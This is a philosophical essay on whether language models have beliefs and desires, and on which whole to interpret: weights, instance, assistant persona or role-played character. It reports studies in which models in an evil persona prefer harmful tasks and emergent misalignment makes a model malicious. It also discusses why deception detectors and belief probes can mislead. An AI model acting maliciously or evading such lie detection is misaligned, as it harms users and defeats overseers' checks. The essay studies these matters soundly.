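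Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention helped to determine what she said. A model that produces the same sentence without any intention hasn't said anything about either kind of bat. They extend this argument to words with only one meaning, because any string of letters could have meant something else, and we need the speaker's intentions to know which conventions apply. "Boot", for instance, can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English.

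One reply is that a model defers to the people who wrote its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that someone who overhears the sentence about the bat can repeat it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and that what her report means then depends on the speaker's intention. But they think such cases are rare, and a model that composes a new sentence has no particular speaker to defer to.

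A parts-first theorist can reply differently. When a model produces the word "bat", it may be in a state that would lead it to write next about wings, or in one that would lead it to write about wickets. If such a state has content, it could do what the woman's intention did. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe a state that is at least something like an intention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a state for "rabbit" became active before the line began and guided the choice of words up to "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin point out that this state came before the action, directed it and brought about what it represented. But the plan was to end a line with a certain *word*, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that the model had this plan and still deny that it ever intended to refer to a rabbit.

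Their claim that models can't have such intentions rests partly on the premise that training on text provides no information about the things words refer to. A parts-first theorist disputes that premise, and someone who already accepts it doesn't need the argument about bats. Other arguments against attributing minds to language models also tend to beg the question, according to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). The paper defends attributing mental states to these models as long as the states are undemanding.

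An interpretationist can avoid the dispute about sentences by starting with how the party planner program moves its figure around the town. An interpreter could try to make sense of those movements before deciding what the program's notes mean, just as Lewis interpreted Karl's movements before interpreting his speech. But the party planner mostly talks, so there is much less nonverbal behavior to interpret than there was with Karl.

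### Sixteen questions about a werewolf

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to language models helps predict what the models do. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, social science experiments whose results the model had to predict, and Werewolf, a game in which the players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. For each case, they asked 16 questions. A few were about how likely something was, and the others called for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out or accept a bet.

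If a model has a belief about a player, its answers should fit together. Suppose it gives a 25 per cent chance that he is the werewolf. A bet that wins 4 points if he is and loses 1 if he isn't has an expected value of

0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25,

so the model should take it. If the prize is only 2 points, the expected value is −0.25 and it should refuse. It should also act against the player if it learns that missing a werewolf is four times as bad as a false accusation, but not if it is only twice as bad.

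Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Inferring two numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and the probability at which they would act was often higher when the same choice was presented as a bet.

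On an interpretationist theory, these results are strong evidence that the best models have something like beliefs. Smolin and Wilder note that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have anything like beliefs. A creature that ran on a giant look-up table could also pass the test, and Robert Williams would say that it believed nothing.

The experiment is less helpful about *what* the models believe. The number might be a model's confidence that the player is the werewolf, or its confidence that a careful reader of the transcript would say so, and in these cases the two would rarely differ. When we choose the first because the questions were about werewolves, we rely on what the English words mean. The interpreter also has to assume that the model wants the points it has been told about, because behaviour alone doesn't settle both beliefs and desires (Papineau's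 problem of one equation with two unknowns).

### Whose beliefs?

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether beliefs belong to a model or to a single run of it. They had two models reason about the same case several times and, after each stretch of reasoning, asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. So two conversations with the same trained weights can produce different answers about whether a player is the werewolf.

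We therefore have to decide which whole we are interpreting. It could be the trained weights, which are the same in every conversation, or the model as it runs in one conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. It could also be a language agent, including its files and tools. If someone deleted the party planner's files, the same language model would no longer want a party.

Another candidate is the character the model plays. Developers train chatbots to produce what a helpful assistant would say, and *Where is the Mind?* describes evidence that this character corresponds to something inside the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) prompted models to play 275 roles and averaged their activity in each. The direction along which these averages differed most had roles like teacher and librarian at one end, close to the default assistant, and roles like ghost and demon at the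 other. In one conversation, a user kept asking a model to attend to its own experience, and the model's activity drifted away from the assistant end as it began to claim to be conscious. When the researchers prevented this drift, the claims disappeared. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) concludes that if a model has a self at all, it is this assistant character.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A museum uses a language agent as a guide and instructs it to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882. A visitor asks how light crosses empty space, and the guide replies that it travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance most physicists then believed in. The guide's memory file has one note to stay in character until the museum closes and another to mention the guidebook.

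| Whole | What it believes about the aether | Why it answered as it did |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Nothing definite, since they also produce denials of the aether in other conversations | No single reason |
| The assistant character | There is no aether | It wants to help the museum by playing a part |
| The Darwin character | The aether carries light | It wants to tell the visitor the truth |
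| The agent with its memory and tools | There is no aether | It wants to stay in character until closing time and sell guidebooks |

On the whole-first view, whether the model's state about the aether is part of a false belief or part of a pretence depends on which row we choose as the whole. Interpretationists can choose the whole that makes behaviour easiest to predict. Beckmann and Butlin report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reject the weights because no single set of beliefs and desires predicts what a model does in all its conversations. Beckmann and Butlin think that the assistant may be stable enough to count as a mind, but that Darwin is only a shallow role. A parts-first theorist such as Shea also needs a whole, because something has to succeed or fail, but he can choose the network that training adjusted without attributing beliefs to it.

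Desires depend on the choice as well. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had a model choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict from the model's activity how much it favoured each task. When the model was in its usual assistant role, harmless tasks scored 4.5 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told it to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored about 1.2 points higher. A similar probe on a separate program that only encoded the text of the conversations did not reverse, so the wording alone doesn't seem to explain the change. Pushing the model's activity up along the probe's direction for one task and down for the other could make it choose the first task about 99 per cent of the time, and doing the opposite could reduce that to about 1 per cent.

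So a single direction serves both characters. Its content may be relative, like "mine" in the Othello network. The direction might represent a task as good by the standards of whichever character is active. That content would depend on a character, as "mine" depends on a player, but the character wouldn't need real desires. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of another set of preferences behind all the characters, which counts against treating the weights as a single agent playing different characters.

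### A probe for belief

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that catching a model lying requires knowing what it believes. It adds that beliefs are harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals, because what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and a model may take a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role. A probe for belief might seem to solve the problem by detecting what the model believes regardless of the role it is playing.

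In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested models playing Darwin and other historical characters. They trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applied it to false claims that the character would have accepted, such as one about the aether. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also tested behaviour by presenting a claim as the model's own, then saying that many experts disagreed and asking whether it was sure. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

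These are their results for the larger of the two models they used to play historical characters:

| Training | Shift in probe score towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on the character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training on harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

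The last row covers emergent misalignment rather than a historical character. In emergent misalignment, training on bad advice in one area makes a model malicious in general. The probe shift in that row is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them.

With only the examples, the model gave Darwin's name and birthplace when asked, but it usually backed down about the aether, and the probe scored the claim much as before. This fits the table's row for an assistant playing a part. The deeper training made the model much more committed to the character's beliefs, but the probe score changed much less than the model's behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as a convenient label for what these tests measure.

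Together with the experiment on preferences, this suggests that a model playing a role may choose as the character would while still representing the facts as the assistant would. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models. If it is right, an interpreter who insists on one character with one set of attitudes may have to take the beliefs from one row of the museum table and the desires from another.

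Other experiments found that the representation of facts can change too. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and made sure it still worked when a prompt told the model to say the opposite of the truth. They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI came to claim it was conscious. Afterwards the probe still worked for basic science, but for questions such as whether the model had conscious experiences, it scored the wrong answers as factual. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with whichever side the model was arguing. A science-fiction story on a similar theme had a much smaller effect.

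Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change of belief. General knowledge stays fairly stable in both studies. Their results on role-play may differ because one used questions about a character's historical beliefs and the other used questions about the subject of the conversation. A probe that is accurate at the start of a conversation may be wrong later, and its score doesn't show whether the model's beliefs have changed or it is playing a different role.

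A probe can also measure the wrong attitude. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on a model's choices between tasks, and it also separated true statements from false ones without being trained to. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might therefore be detecting what the model favours rather than what it believes.

### What would justify the label

Suppose a company sells a probe as a detector of what a model believes, and the score is low when the museum guide mentions the aether. A whole-first theorist will say that the company can't yet call it a belief detector. Someone must first choose a whole and show that a single set of beliefs and desires predicts what it does, as Smolin and Wilder did for their three areas. Then the probe has to agree with those beliefs even when they are false. If the model's bets show that it wrongly takes a player to be the werewolf, a belief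 detector should agree with the bets. Probes trained on true and false statements may well detect truth instead, and so agree with the facts.

On the parts-first view, the state could represent a claim as true without the model believing the claim. Lampinen and colleagues cite Ravfogel and colleagues, who argue that models can come to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A state that registered truth would help a model predict whether the next sentence will be reliable, even if the model did not care whether anything was true. To support attributing this content to the state, researchers would have to show that its correlation with truth explains the model's success better than its correlation with something else, such as how familiar a statement is.

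A state that seems to represent what is true might instead represent what people would call true, and this rival content is especially hard to exclude. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about rain and temperature but have no measurements of sunshine. In training, a system that reports its own best estimate can look exactly like one that predicts what people would rate as true. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training relies on feedback and depends only on how the system behaves, it cannot guarantee an honest system, even when the feedback is always correct. A probe trained on statements people have labelled faces a similar problem, since the state it finds might have either content. The proof doesn't rule out telling the two apart by looking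 inside the system, and researchers could try this with questions that most people get wrong but that the model has enough information to get right.

A two-tier theorist needs both kinds of evidence, because function gives the state its content and interpretation gives the model its beliefs. He also has to show that the state affects what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder didn't look inside their models, but researchers could use their questions to test this. They could look for a direction in the model's activity that matches the inferred degree of belief, shift the activity along it, and ask all 16 questions again. If the state provides the model with evidence about the player, the stated probabilities, bets and votes should all change together, and the same shift should push the bets the other way when the payoffs for winning and losing are swapped. If only the stated probability changed,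 the state would look more like an instruction about what to say. Repeating the test while the model played Darwin would show whether the character's bets also followed the state, and so whether the probe was measuring Darwin's belief or the assistant's.
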